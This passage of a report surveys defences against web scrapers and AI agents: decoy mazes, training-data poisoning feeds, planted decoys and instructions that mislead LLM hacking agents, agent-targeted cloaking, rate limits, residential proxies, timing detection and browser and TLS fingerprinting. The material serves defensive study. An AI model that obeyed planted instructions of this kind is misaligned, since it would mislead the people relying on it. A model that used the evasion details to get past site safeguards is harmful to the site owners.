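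*Out of Sight* (2026) describes CAPE, a method that protects text at a later step, when an agent condenses what it has read into notes for reuse. CAPE's developers report that it reduced accuracy by 59.7% in agent workflows built on LangGraph and GitHub Copilot.

### Hidden links and mazes

A hidden link is a much lighter decoy, using almost none of the site's resources. The browser does not display it, so a person never clicks it, but a program that collects every link in the HTML may request the page behind it. The crawler wastes that request, and the site can infer that the visitor is probably a program and then block it or respond in another way.

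AI Labyrinth, which Cloudflare introduced in March 2025, uses hidden links to lead crawlers into a maze of linked pages that a language model wrote in advance. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that once a customer turns the feature on, Cloudflare adds the hidden links when it detects a crawler that ignores the site's refusal to be crawled. The text is about real science, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation, but it has nothing to do with the site. A crawler that follows the links uses time and computing power on material of little use to it.

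Cloudflare prefers trapping crawlers in a maze of decoy pages to blocking them, because a blocked operator learns that the site has detected its crawler and changes tactics. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into the maze, so it uses such visits to train its detection models. According to *AI Labyrinth*, a Cloudflare documentation page from August 2026, the company also records the trapped crawlers' details for use by all customers who block AI bots.

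The maze is little burden for the site owner, since Cloudflare stores the pages ahead of time and includes the feature in its free plan. Its effect on crawlers is unknown. Cloudflare's announcement gives no figures for how long they stay in the maze or how much less of the real site they copy. Cloudflare acknowledges that bots have learned to look for hidden links, and says that a network of realistic pages should be harder to spot. Fayolle and colleagues left AI Labyrinth out of their 2026 tests of bot controls because it redirects bots that Cloudflare has already identified rather than blocking them.

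Site owners can also run their own mazes. A developer released one called Nepenthes in January 2025, two months before Cloudflare's, according to heise online's *AI labyrinth to ward off unwanted bots*. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines two other tools. One of them, Iocaine, sits in front of an existing website and answers requests that match its rules with strings of words, titles and links to more such pages. These pages take little computing power to generate and are meant to use up the crawler's resources.

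Poison Fountain is meant to spoil training data. Participating websites forward matching requests to a central feed, which responds each time with new text resembling technical documentation and source code with errors in it. The feed returns generated text at every address, including robots.txt, so a crawler that checks there for rules finds none.

Both tools can achieve their full purpose only if crawlers fetch the pages, and poisoning also requires a developer to keep those pages and train on them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* looked for the generated pages in the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or store, so outside researchers cannot tell how much of the generated text entered a training set or whether a filter removed it.

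### Slow responses and the balance of costs

A tarpit answers a suspected crawler very slowly, for example by sending a page a few characters at a time. The crawler has to wait, but the server must keep the connection open too, and a small server can hold only a limited number. A proof-of-work puzzle instead puts nearly all the work on the visitor's machine. Delay most affects visitors that handle one page at a time, as browsing agents usually do. A bulk crawler with thousands of open connections loses little when one of them stalls. Only the crawler's operator can see how much time a tarpit wastes, so independent measurements are as scarce as they are for mazes.

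Tests with hacking agents, which are language models that try to break into computers, give some idea of whether a scraper's operator or the site using decoys pays more. *Honeyval* (2026) evaluated decoy web servers that use a language model to make up each reply. Most of the agents sent these servers considerably more requests than they sent to a decoy with fixed rules. In most pairings of an agent with one of these servers, the server cost less to run.

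That advantage would probably not carry over to bulk scraping, because a plain HTTP crawler can collect pages without a model, whereas a hacking agent relies on one to decide what to do next. A site that used a model to write a new page for each request could easily spend more than the crawler's operator. Cloudflare avoids this by generating its pages in advance, and Iocaine by producing text that doesn't need to be based on an article.

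### Decoys against hacking agents

Deception has had stronger tests in computer security than in scraping. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted misleading information as decoys on 11 practice machines built for hacking exercises. They ran a hacking agent based on GPT-4o three times on each machine without the decoys and three times with them, and the agent never broke in when the decoys were present.

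The paper reports this as a 100% success rate, but even without decoys the agent completed the break-in stage in only 14 of 33 runs, and it never did so on four of the machines. A separate test better measures each decoy's reliability. When agents using four different models read a planted item, it had the intended effect in 55–68% of cases, depending on the model. An agent exploring a machine is likely to meet several such items, so the chance that at least one works is higher.

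Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested agents prepared for the decoys. These agents either still fell for most of them or became so suspicious that they rejected a quarter or more of the harmless information they saw. Browsing agents that scrape have a similar problem because they also must act on information they can't easily check. But a crawler that stores every page doesn't act on the contents, so the decoys would not mislead anything until someone used the data.

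The experiment used models from 2024. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports a newer test that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models from ten providers with those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people.

Decoys that instruct the model may stop working sooner than those that give it false information. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that their decoys were generally less effective when phrased as instructions, often because the model recognised the manipulation. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions and that some attacking agents can recognise decoy servers. WebCloak's hidden text is therefore likely to become less effective as models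 improve. Its random tag names do not depend on the model following instructions, and in the tests they kept recovery below 1% without the hidden text.

### How often sites already treat agents differently

Cloaking means serving one page to people and another to programs. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites do this to AI agents. In October 2026 they requested pages from the 10,000 most popular web domains and got usable results from 4,705 distinct sites. They fetched each page under the names of AI bots and as Chrome, keeping everything else about the request the same. They also fetched each page as Chrome several times, because news pages and advertisements change from minute to minute, and counted only differences larger than this normal variation.

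A request under the name ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Depending on the AI name used, 18–28% of sites refused the request and 3–5% altered the page. Most of the alterations had nothing to do with AI. An invented research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so AI names accounted for at most 1.7 percentage points more. Many of the altered pages were shorter versions or versions for programs that do not run JavaScript.

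Only four sites sent agents, but not browsers, text addressed to AI systems or sponsored copy. Two sent documentation for coding agents, and one sent an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI bots a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, which neither people nor Googlebot received. Sites usually address language models openly. About 17% of the domains that returned a page published llms.txt, a public file of information for models, and around 70 sites used it to tell models how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend.

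These figures suggest that in late 2026 popular sites mostly refused AI bots and seldom tried to deceive them. However, Chen and colleagues could not send requests from the AI companies' own addresses. When they had Anthropic's real fetcher request pages that had refused their imitation of it, it received 77% of them, so many sites were refusing the imitation because they could not verify its name. The study also used declared bot names throughout, so it may have missed mazes that sites reserve for disguised scrapers.

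### Harm to other visitors, and the visitors that decoys miss

WebCloak's hidden misleading text may still reach blind users, because some of it is in the alt attribute, the picture description that screen readers read aloud. A blind shopper might hear that a product photo is a placeholder, or hear no description at all. Li and colleagues asked their 35 participants about appearance, speed and errors, but not about screen readers. The pictures also need JavaScript to appear, although the researchers cite an estimate that fewer than 0.2% of users turn it off.

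Other hidden decoys carry a similar risk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends invisible questions for catching bots that fill in online surveys, but warns that Safari's reader mode and some browser extensions may display them. A person who answered one would look like a bot. A site can also hide decoy links from screen readers, but it has to do this deliberately and test it.

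Decoys are easier to keep away from search engines when they are separate pages. Cloudflare marks its maze pages so that search engines do not index them, adds a "nofollow" tag to the links and does not show them to verified crawlers. A site that alters its real pages may lose its pictures from image search if it serves the altered version to search crawlers. To exempt those crawlers, it needs a reliable way to recognise them, because other bots use their names.

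People who send an agent to read for them can also be misled. Chen and colleagues gave six language models the agent's version of a page and the browser's version, and compared their answers. When the agent's version omitted part of the page, the share of pages with materially different answers was 61–78 percentage points higher than when the models read two ordinary browser copies. Users see only the answer, so they cannot tell that the site withheld anything. A shop that serves decoys to a customer's agent may lose a sale without the customer or the shop knowing why.

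How many scrapers a decoy catches depends on how the site deploys it. A hidden link shown to everyone catches only programs that follow links indiscriminately. It misses scrapers that work from a list of known addresses and browsing agents that use only what appears on screen. Sites use AI Labyrinth and similar mazes only on visitors they have already flagged as suspicious, usually by network address, fingerprint or behaviour. A scraper that passes for a household reader gets the real pages.

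## Rate limits and rotating home addresses

A scraper that copies a whole catalogue makes far more requests than any shopper does. Rate limits exploit this difference, usually by capping the requests from each IP address. The cap becomes ineffective when an operator spreads the requests over thousands of addresses, which residential proxies supply from ordinary homes.

### How a rate limit counts

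Many rate limits use a rule called the token bucket. The site keeps a count of tokens, the "bucket", for each address. Every request uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the site refuses or delays further requests. If a bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a minute, one address can make at most B + rt requests in any period of t minutes.

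If the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 60 a minute, a reader can open 20 pages in quick succession and then continue at one a second. A program that runs for an hour can get at most 3,620 pages. The bucket's size allows for the bursts in which people browse, and the refill rate caps the speed over longer periods. A site that counts every file a browser requests needs a much higher limit than one that counts only pages.

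Limiting the request rate of each address works well against a single machine. If the limit is 60 requests a minute, one address needs about 11.6 days to copy a million pages. But a scraper that sends one request a minute from each of 10,000 addresses can copy the same pages in 100 minutes. The site receives about 167 requests a second, while each address stays far below the limit.

A stricter limit does not solve the problem. To make the job take 11.6 days again, the site would have to allow each address only one request every 2.8 hours, which would turn away almost any reader who clicked on a second page. One network operator on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for engineers who run North American networks, found rate limiting ineffective because the bots' requests came from different address ranges.

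### Many people behind one address

Counting requests by address can also penalise human visitors. The older address format, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers use carrier-grade NAT, which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. If 1,000 customers share an address and a site allows it 60 requests a minute, each can make about one request every 17 minutes when all are active.

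Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, measured how rate limits affect IP addresses shared by many users on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare scores each request for signs of automation. It labelled 4.8% of requests from the median shared address as coming from bots, compared with 4.7% for other addresses. The mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. Yet shared addresses ran into rate limits three times as often. This most affects users in Africa and parts of Asia, where internet providers have few addresses for their many users.

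A site cannot recognise a shared address from its traffic volume alone, because a busy crawler also sends many requests. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) used the daily rhythm of the traffic instead. One household's requests rise and fall erratically, but those of a large group follow a smooth curve that peaks at the same time each day. The researchers broke each address's hourly request counts into regular waves. They classed the address as massively shared if the 24-hour wave was the strongest and the three strongest waves together closely reproduced the original curve. When they combined traffic from separate households on one US provider, the total consistently passed this test once it included about 75 households.

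Hsu and colleagues applied the method to a week of July 2025 logs from a large content-delivery network, a company that serves web pages from machines close to readers. Fewer than 2% of active addresses carried over 40% of the traffic, and the share was growing. A site that gives every address the same limit is therefore likely to misjudge a large part of its audience. It can raise the limit for shared addresses, but any scraper behind them then gets the higher limit too.

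### Address reputation

Reputation lists score each address by what it has done elsewhere. Security companies compile them from reports of attacks, spam and scraping, which they collect from their own sensors and their customers' logs. A site can then refuse or slow visitors whose addresses have bad scores. This works best for data centres, where a server may keep the same address for months. Few people browse from a data centre, so a site can also restrict its whole address range with little harm to readers.

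Home connections are harder to score. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, gives several reasons. Internet providers regularly reassign home addresses, so a bad record may describe a previous customer. Households also vary greatly in how they use the internet, which makes unusual activity hard to spot. And a device that relays a scraper's requests may share its address with a family that is shopping or reading the news.

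The security company GreyNoise runs sensors that record unwanted connections across the internet. Its *The Invisible Army* covers 4 billion sessions between 29 November 2025 and 27 February 2026. Home connections made up 39% of the addresses, and 78% of those home addresses appeared in only one or two sessions, which is the most widely quoted figure on how quickly these addresses change. GreyNoise concludes that by the time a list flags a home address, the activity has already moved to another.

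The 78% is a share of addresses, not traffic, and GreyNoise's sensors record attacks and scans, so the figure does not show how long a scraper keeps an address. An address that reached the sensors once may have been busy on other sites. Some of the home addresses belonged to computers infected with worms that had nothing to do with proxy services. When GreyNoise checked a sample against another company's data, 38% of the supposed home connections turned out to be misclassified servers or scanners.

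Earlier studies disagree about how many proxy addresses appear on blocklists. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026) cites research that found most of them missing from known blocklists. *Residential Proxy Detection* (Barnes and Vezich Tamayo, 2026), a Stanford University student project, cites a later analysis that found 86% of them on threat lists. Timing may matter more than coverage. The Stanford project also cites a study of Chinese proxy services that found 91% of proxies lasted less than ten days, so a list could eventually include most addresses but add them too late to stop the scraper.

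### Where the home addresses come from

A customer of a residential proxy service sends a request to the service's gateway, which passes it to a device in someone's home. The device forwards the request to the website and sends the reply back the same way. To sell this at scale, the service needs its code running on a very large number of devices.

Estimates of how many home addresses proxy services can use are rough. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RTT*, put the total for Bright Data, which they describe as the largest provider, at more than 72 million in 195 countries. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reports a figure for the United States alone from the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group. Adding such figures together would count many devices more than once, because addresses change hands and services resell one another's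 capacity.

Many of the devices join through apps. A proxy company gives developers a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, and pays them to include it in their apps. Clark and colleagues assembled 3,781 Android apps containing code from eight proxy networks, building on an earlier study which found that the apps' consent notices were often misleading or missing. Most of the apps had since disappeared from the download site the researchers checked. Their classifier found the same network's code in 65.6% of 212 apps that they could still analyse. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, also names browser extensions, smart TV apps, pirated video games and cheap digital picture frames as carriers.

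Other people install proxy software deliberately. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a reward, a premium feature or a little money in return for unused bandwidth. The offer sounds harmless because a home connection is idle most of the time. The user may not realise that strangers' requests will reach websites from the household's address.

Some devices arrive with the software already installed. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) describes XCPE, a botnet, or network of devices controlled by malicious software. Google and other investigators concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had built the software into more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Several residential proxy services then resold the owners' connections.

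Such cases may make the whole market look more sinister than it is. According to IST, very few devices in residential proxy networks carry malware, and most run software that seems normal but also relays traffic. The difference hardly matters to a website, because the requests look the same whether the device's owner agreed to relay traffic, misunderstood the terms or never knew.

#### How much of the demand comes from AI

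IST attributes part of the residential proxy industry's growth to companies that hide their collection of AI training data. Andrew Morris, GreyNoise's chief architect, says in Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* that AI scrapers have "massively driven up demand" for these networks.

Proxy companies' advertising is weak evidence for this. Synthient, which tracks proxy networks, notes that many of the largest sellers have rebranded around AI, implying that AI is a main use of their product. Synthient calls this "AI washing".

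Barnes and Vezich Tamayo enrolled one connection in two bandwidth-sharing services and recorded about 69 hours of the traffic that passed through it. Online shops and advertising companies were the most common destinations, which fits price scraping and advertising fraud better than the collection of text for AI training. But one American address over such a short period is a tiny sample.

### Action against the proxy networks

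On 28 January 2026 Google announced that it had begun to cut the supply of devices to IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. It took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices, and set Android's built-in protection to remove apps that contained IPIDEA's code. *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (Babu, 2026) reports that IPIDEA operated at least 13 proxy brands and that Google found its code in over 600 Android apps and 3,075 Windows files. Google said it had reduced the available pool of devices "by millions".

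Google justified the action mainly by pointing to hacking. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) reports that Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's connections in a single week. iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations* reports that IPIDEA denied any malicious intent and said it operated transparently.

GreyNoise estimates that IPIDEA had 9 to 11 million daily active proxies before the action and lost about 40% of its capacity afterwards. Sessions from home addresses with technical signatures linked to IPIDEA fell by 46% between December and February, while sessions from data centres rose. GreyNoise thinks operators were replacing lost home connections with rented servers. It reports that the operators refilled the network within weeks.

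In the next large action, on 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, a service owned by Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). Two weeks earlier, three security firms had connected NetNut to a botnet called Popa. NetNut's customers used its connections for mass content scraping as well as for advertising fraud and account theft.

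Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut's proxy network had at least 2 million devices. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control the devices and again set Android to warn users and disable the affected apps. Google expected this to affect other sellers too, because many popular proxy brands were reselling NetNut's network under their own names.

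The same resale market also helps the networks recover. After the action against IPIDEA, Google found that proxy providers that had lost devices began buying capacity from their competitors. Someone running a scraper could therefore keep the same provider while their requests went through another company's devices. Google concluded that lasting results would require action against several connected providers at once.

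In November, Google and its partners acted against XCPE, the TV-box botnet. Krebs reports that experts expected this to cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines. Each action removes capacity and may raise the price of home connections, but the published results are counts of devices and attack sessions, so the effect on scraping is unknown.

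### Detecting a relay by timing

A website can sometimes recognise a proxied connection from its timing, even when the address has a clean record. Before a page loads, the site's server and the visitor exchange short messages, first to set up the TCP connection that carries the data and then to begin TLS encryption. The server can time each reply.

When a person connects directly, the same machine answers both the TCP and TLS messages, so the two round trips take about the same time. With a residential proxy, the household's device answers the TCP message, but it cannot answer the TLS message because it forwards encrypted data without decrypting it. The TLS message has to travel on through the proxy service to the scraper's own computer and back, so the reply takes longer.

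In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this idea over 110 days in 2022. They placed 22 rented cloud machines in 11 locations around the world and had them connect to one another directly and through four commercial proxy services. The method correctly classified 99.01% of 92.7 million connections. It wrongly flagged 0.04% of direct connections and missed 1.93% of those made through a proxy. The method needs no code on the visitor's device and can classify a connection before the site sends any content.

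The method does not flag visitors who use a virtual private network (VPN), which many people use for privacy, because a typical VPN does not split the TCP connection. However, its low false-alarm rate may not hold on a public website. All the direct connections in the experiment came from cloud machines, whereas many visitors use home Wi-Fi or mobile networks, where delays vary more.

Barnes and Vezich Tamayo repeated the measurement with another proxy service and servers in five regions. The typical difference between the two round trips was about 4 milliseconds for direct connections and 246–265 milliseconds for proxied ones, so the signal was still clear in 2026. They also defeated the signal in a simulation. Ali and colleagues also found that detection by timing differences alone was fragile against a determined provider, although they knew of no commercial service using such evasion.

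#### False alarms when proxies are rare

Ali and colleagues developed a detector that websites can use to identify proxied connections. It combines many measurements of a connection's first 20 packets, the small units in which data travels. In tests on traffic from Bright Data, it found 98% of the proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the direct ones.

The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common proxies are among a site's visitors. In one test, the researchers mixed 10 proxied connections with 2,000 direct ones, making proxies about 0.5% of the total. The detector found all ten but also flagged about four direct connections, so only 71% of its alarms were correct. If proxies made up 0.1% of traffic and the error rate stayed the same, about two-thirds of alarms would be false. With the error rates from the BADPASS experiment, about 92% of alarms would be correct when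 proxies made up 0.5% of traffic.

These tests used one proxy provider, simulated browsing and few proxied connections, so the percentages are rough. They suggest that a site should use the result as one sign among several, for example to lower a visitor's rate limit, but not to block the visitor outright.

Correctly detecting a residential proxy does not identify a scraper either. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) lists market research, price comparison, app testing and security research among the legal uses of these proxies.

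Internet providers are better placed to find the devices, because they can see a device's long-lasting connection to the proxy service's gateway as well as the requests it forwards. In tests by Ali and colleagues, a detector for internet providers found 98% of these gateway connections and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other traffic. A provider could use such a detector to warn a household that one of its devices is relaying strangers' traffic.

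### Limits that count something else

Instead of keeping one token bucket per address, a site can keep one for any label it can attach to a request, such as the session, type of client software or network. A good label groups a scraper's requests together without including many readers' requests.

A limit on each session or account still works when the address changes, and it suits pages that require a login. On open pages, the site has to decide how many requests to allow from a visitor who has no session yet, and a strict limit inconveniences every new reader. The operator on the NANOG mailing list also reported that shop owners resist asking for a login before the payment stage, because they want customers to be able to buy as guests.

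Some measurements support basing rate limits on client signatures, such as the TLS fingerprint. The household's device forwards the scraper's TLS messages unchanged, so the site receives the signature of the scraper's software whichever home the request comes through. Barnes and Vezich Tamayo recorded 21,621 connections through one proxy service, with only 42 distinct signatures, and 12,261 through another, with 23. A limit on each signature would therefore have grouped hundreds of connections that might look unrelated if each came from a different home.

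GreyNoise recommends fingerprints for the same reason, and used them to follow IPIDEA's traffic. But neither project tested a rate limit based on signatures. Everyone with the same version of a popular browser may share a signature, so a strict limit on a common signature would block many readers. The method is more promising for software that few people browse with.

Counting requests by network gives one allowance to an entire internet provider or hosting company. GreyNoise's data suggest that this would do little against widely distributed traffic. The home addresses it recorded belonged to 683 internet providers, none of which accounted for more than 8% of the residential attack traffic. A limit low enough to reduce that traffic would also affect each provider's ordinary customers. Counting by network makes more sense for data centres, where it could catch some of the traffic that moved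 to rented servers after the IPIDEA action.

#### Expensive pages and stored copies

A site can also set limits according to the work a request causes. An article that rarely changes takes little work to serve, while a search may make the server go through a large database. The site could deduct one token for the article and 20 for the search, so a full bucket of 20 tokens allows 20 articles or a single search. This slows a visitor who runs one search after another, but 10,000 addresses that each run an occasional search can still overload the server.

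To prevent that, the site can cap the total number of searches it runs, whoever requests them. Suppose the server can handle 50 searches a second, readers request 10 and a scraper requests 167. If the server accepts 50 of the 177 at random, it stays online, but only 28% of the readers' searches succeed. The cap protects readers better if the site serves logged-in or established visitors first.

Caching, or keeping a finished copy of a page and serving it repeatedly, reduces the work a server does for each request. This leaves more capacity for readers, but it does not stop anyone from copying the page. Wikimedia found that caching helps less with the obscure pages that crawlers request.

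Some pages, such as shopping carts, cannot be cached because they differ for each visitor. The operator on the NANOG list describes bots that add items to carts, possibly to see the discounts. This can leave a small shop with hundreds of abandoned carts and far more load than its system was designed for. Tighter limits on adding to a cart could help without slowing people who are only looking at products. The arithmetic supports such limits, but their effectiveness against scrapers that use home addresses has yet to be measured.

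### Households that share a flagged address

When a site or a reputation list flags a home address, it affects the people who live there as well as the scraper. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that people whose devices relay proxy traffic may have their own activity flagged as suspicious or blocked. A family with an infected TV box might face extra checks or refusals on its laptops and phones, with no indication of why. IST considers it almost certain that blocking residential addresses will harm real users.

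When an internet provider puts many homes behind one address, a single relay can damage the reputation of them all. Giotsas and Fayed quote a 2015 warning from Ofcom, the UK's telecommunications regulator, that blocking one such address could affect a provider's entire subscriber base. When a provider reassigns an address, the next household can also inherit its bad record until the entry on the list expires.

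Sites can reduce this harm by letting flags on home addresses expire quickly and by treating shared addresses differently. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that sorts addresses into carrier-grade NAT, VPN or proxy, and single-customer, with 98% accuracy. Hsu and colleagues mention a technical specification from May 2026 that lets internet providers report which of their addresses are shared, though it is unclear how many will use it.

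Detection by timing has an advantage here because it is applied to each connection separately. If a TV box relays a scraper's request while someone in the same home reads the news on a laptop, the two connections come from the same address, but only the relayed one should show the long delay. The site can then slow the scraper and still serve the person reading the news.

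## Browser and network fingerprints

A scraper that switches to another residential IP address usually keeps the same software, so sites use fingerprinting to identify the software and device instead of the address. A site can compare a visitor's TLS and browser fingerprints with those of known automation tools, and check whether the details the visitor reports about its browser and device are consistent.

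### How JA4 condenses the handshake

JA4 turns a client's opening TLS message, with its lists of ciphers (methods of encryption) and extensions (optional features), into a code with three parts. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a 2024 post for Cloudflare, break down the code that Chrome on Linux produced at the time, `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`:

| Part of the code | Meaning |
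|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP (q would mean QUIC, a newer alternative) |
| 13 | The newest TLS version on offer is 1.3 |
| d | The message names the domain the client wants to reach |
| 15 | The client lists 15 ciphers |
| 16 | It lists 16 extensions |
| h2 | It wants to use HTTP/2 once the connection is up |
| 8daaf6152771 | A hash of the sorted cipher list |
| 02713d6af862 | A hash of the sorted extension list and the signature methods |

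A hash is a short code computed from a longer text. Identical lists always give identical hashes, so a site can compare two clients by their hashes instead of their full lists.

JA4's predecessor, JA3, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2017, hashed the extensions in the order the client sent them. In early 2023 Google made Chrome shuffle that order, partly so that servers would not depend on a fixed pattern and fail when Chrome changed. The same copy of Chrome then produced a different JA3 code with each connection. JA4 sorts the extensions before hashing them to remove the effect of the shuffling.

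Dividing the JA4 code into three parts makes it easier to track clients that change only some of their details. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes a scanner that kept changing the one cipher it offered. Each change produced an unrelated JA3 code but altered only the middle part of the JA4 code, so GreyNoise could track the scanner by the other two parts.

A JA4 fingerprint rarely belongs to a single program. Most programs written in Go have the fingerprint of Go's own TLS library, and the same applies to Python and Java. A browser can also have several fingerprints. APNIC lists four for Chrome, depending on whether the connection uses TCP or QUIC and whether it is new or resumed. But Cloudflare's documentation page *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* points out that a client's fingerprint does not depend on which server it contacts. A company that protects many websites can therefore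 learn a scraper's fingerprint on one and recognise it on the others.

### What a browser fingerprint adds

JA4 describes only the networking software, whereas a browser fingerprint covers the rest of the browser and the device. FingerprintJS, an open-source library that websites and researchers use, collects more than 30 attributes, including preferred languages and the amount of device memory.

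A script can read many of these attributes from the browser. It can also measure some of them, for example by having the browser lay out a piece of text and recording its size in pixels. The result depends on the device's fonts and display settings, so it may contradict what the browser reports about itself.

### Matching known automation

The simplest use of a fingerprint is to look it up in a list of known tools. This works well against plain HTTP programs, whose handshakes usually identify them even when they send Chrome's user agent.

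Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, tried to measure how well JA4 alone can separate bots from people. They trained classifiers on a community database of 227,404 fingerprint records, leaving out well-known crawlers such as Googlebot. Their best model classified 98.6% of the test records correctly. That figure is hard to trust because they labelled a record as a bad bot only if its application name contained the word "bot", and they also gave that name to the classifier. A scraper without "bot" in its name therefore counted as harmless. Parts of the JA4 code were still the most influential inputs in their analysis, so the handshake probably did carry useful information.

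Jarad and Bıçakcı rate JA4's protection as high against scripts and false user agents, but low or absent against programs that control a real browser.

A code that appears on no list may still belong to a person. When JA3 was new, some of Cloudflare's customers blocked unfamiliar codes, then discovered that these came from a new browser release or an update to a phone's operating system. Bocharov and Martinetti describe how Cloudflare tried to prevent this with JA4. For each code, Cloudflare calculates how the clients that share it have behaved across its network in the past hour, including what proportion of their requests carried a browser's user agent (94.2% in an example for Chrome). At the time, Cloudflare was analysing more than 15 million different JA4 codes a day, far too many for a site owner to research individually.

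Lists of browser attributes work best for detecting agents that run in the cloud. An operator that starts every session from the same set-up gives all its agents nearly the same fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues separately found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 by 960 pixel screen. However, a new set-up can make a listed fingerprint obsolete, and some of ChatGPT Agent's other attributes changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data.

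### Real browsers on people's own machines

Neither browser nor network fingerprints show whether a person or a program is controlling the browser. If an agent controls Chrome on someone's laptop, the site receives much the same fingerprints as when the owner browses, because Chrome opens the connection with its usual handshake and the fonts, screen and processor are still the laptop's.

In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, most cloud agents had a main JA4 code that no other tool shared, while agents on a local machine often had the same codes as a person using Chrome on that machine. Wang and colleagues found that three agents, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude's Chrome extension and the open-source Browser-Use, produced identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. This is one reason their classifier scored only 0.82 out of 1 using browser attributes alone.

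Even that score may overstate how well browser attributes separate agents from people. None of the agents in the study shared a fingerprint with a human participant, but the participants used their own computers and the agents ran on the researchers' machines. An agent running on a participant's laptop might well have had the same fingerprint as its owner's browser. To recognise such an agent, a site would need to observe its behaviour or have the agent identify itself.

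### Why altered attributes contradict each other

Some bots report false attributes to avoid matching a list of known bots. A site can check whether the attributes are consistent, even if it has never seen the bot before. The user agent should match the handshake, a phone should report a screen size that its maker sells, and the browser's time zone should match the location of the network address.

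Consistency is difficult to fake because some attributes limit what others can plausibly be. The device's name, for instance, limits the plausible values for the screen, touch input, memory, processor and browser version. A bot that changes one of these and leaves the others alone may describe a device that does not exist. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes of some tools made them easier to detect.

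Skyvern, an open-source browsing agent, is a milder example. Wang and colleagues ran it on a Mac alongside four other agents. Skyvern did not change the operating system's name, but it reported a different screen size from the others, no plugins, and New York's time zone instead of Los Angeles's. It gave the same values on Linux. Any one of these values could come from a real user, such as a traveller whose laptop is set to the wrong time zone, so a site has to decide how many oddities it will accept.

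### A test on half a million purchased visits

In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested consistency checks on bots whose sellers promised they would pass for people. The researchers bought visits from 20 services on SEOClerks, an online marketplace for web traffic. Some publishers use such traffic to inflate views of their advertisements. These bots were therefore built for advertising fraud rather than scraping, but like scrapers, they had to resemble ordinary visitors.

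The visits went to a honeysite, a website that researchers build to attract and record bots. Each service received a different web address containing a random string, and the site recorded only requests that included one of these strings. The study's main strength is that the researchers knew which service had sent each request, so they did not have to rely on a detector to identify the bots. They recorded 507,080 requests between September and November 2023.

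Two commercial detectors classified every request. DataDome missed 44.56% of them, and BotD, from the makers of FingerprintJS, missed 52.93%. At the time, DataDome advertised 99% accuracy and BotD 99.5%.

Detection rates varied widely between services. DataDome missed 2.6% of the requests from one service and 97% of those from another, while BotD missed almost none from one service and every request from three others. A service that did well against one detector often did badly against the other. The third-largest, for example, got 75% of its requests past DataDome but only 10% past BotD. Only two services, both small, got more than 80% past both, so the two detectors together would probably have caught many more bots than either did alone.

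Most of the traffic came from hosting companies. Public blocklists covered the networks behind 82.5% of the requests, so a site that blocked those networks would have stopped most of these bots without fingerprinting. Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that the detectors avoid this because real people also use some of the networks.

#### Finding the contradictions

The requests contained clear signs of altered attributes. Real iPhones have 12 screen resolutions, but requests labelled as coming from iPhones reported 83. One service promised visitors from Europe, and 99.8% of its requests had European network addresses, but only 56% had a matching browser time zone. Many requests also carried the same cookie, so they should have come from one device, yet they listed several processor types.

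The researchers used a partly automatic method to turn such observations into rules. They first grouped related attributes, such as those that describe the screen. Within each group, a program counted how many values of one attribute appeared with each value of another. A real phone model comes in only a few configurations, so bots were probably imitating any model that appeared with dozens. The researchers examined these cases first and wrote a rule for each impossible combination, such as an iPhone without a touchscreen or Apple's Safari browser running on Linux.

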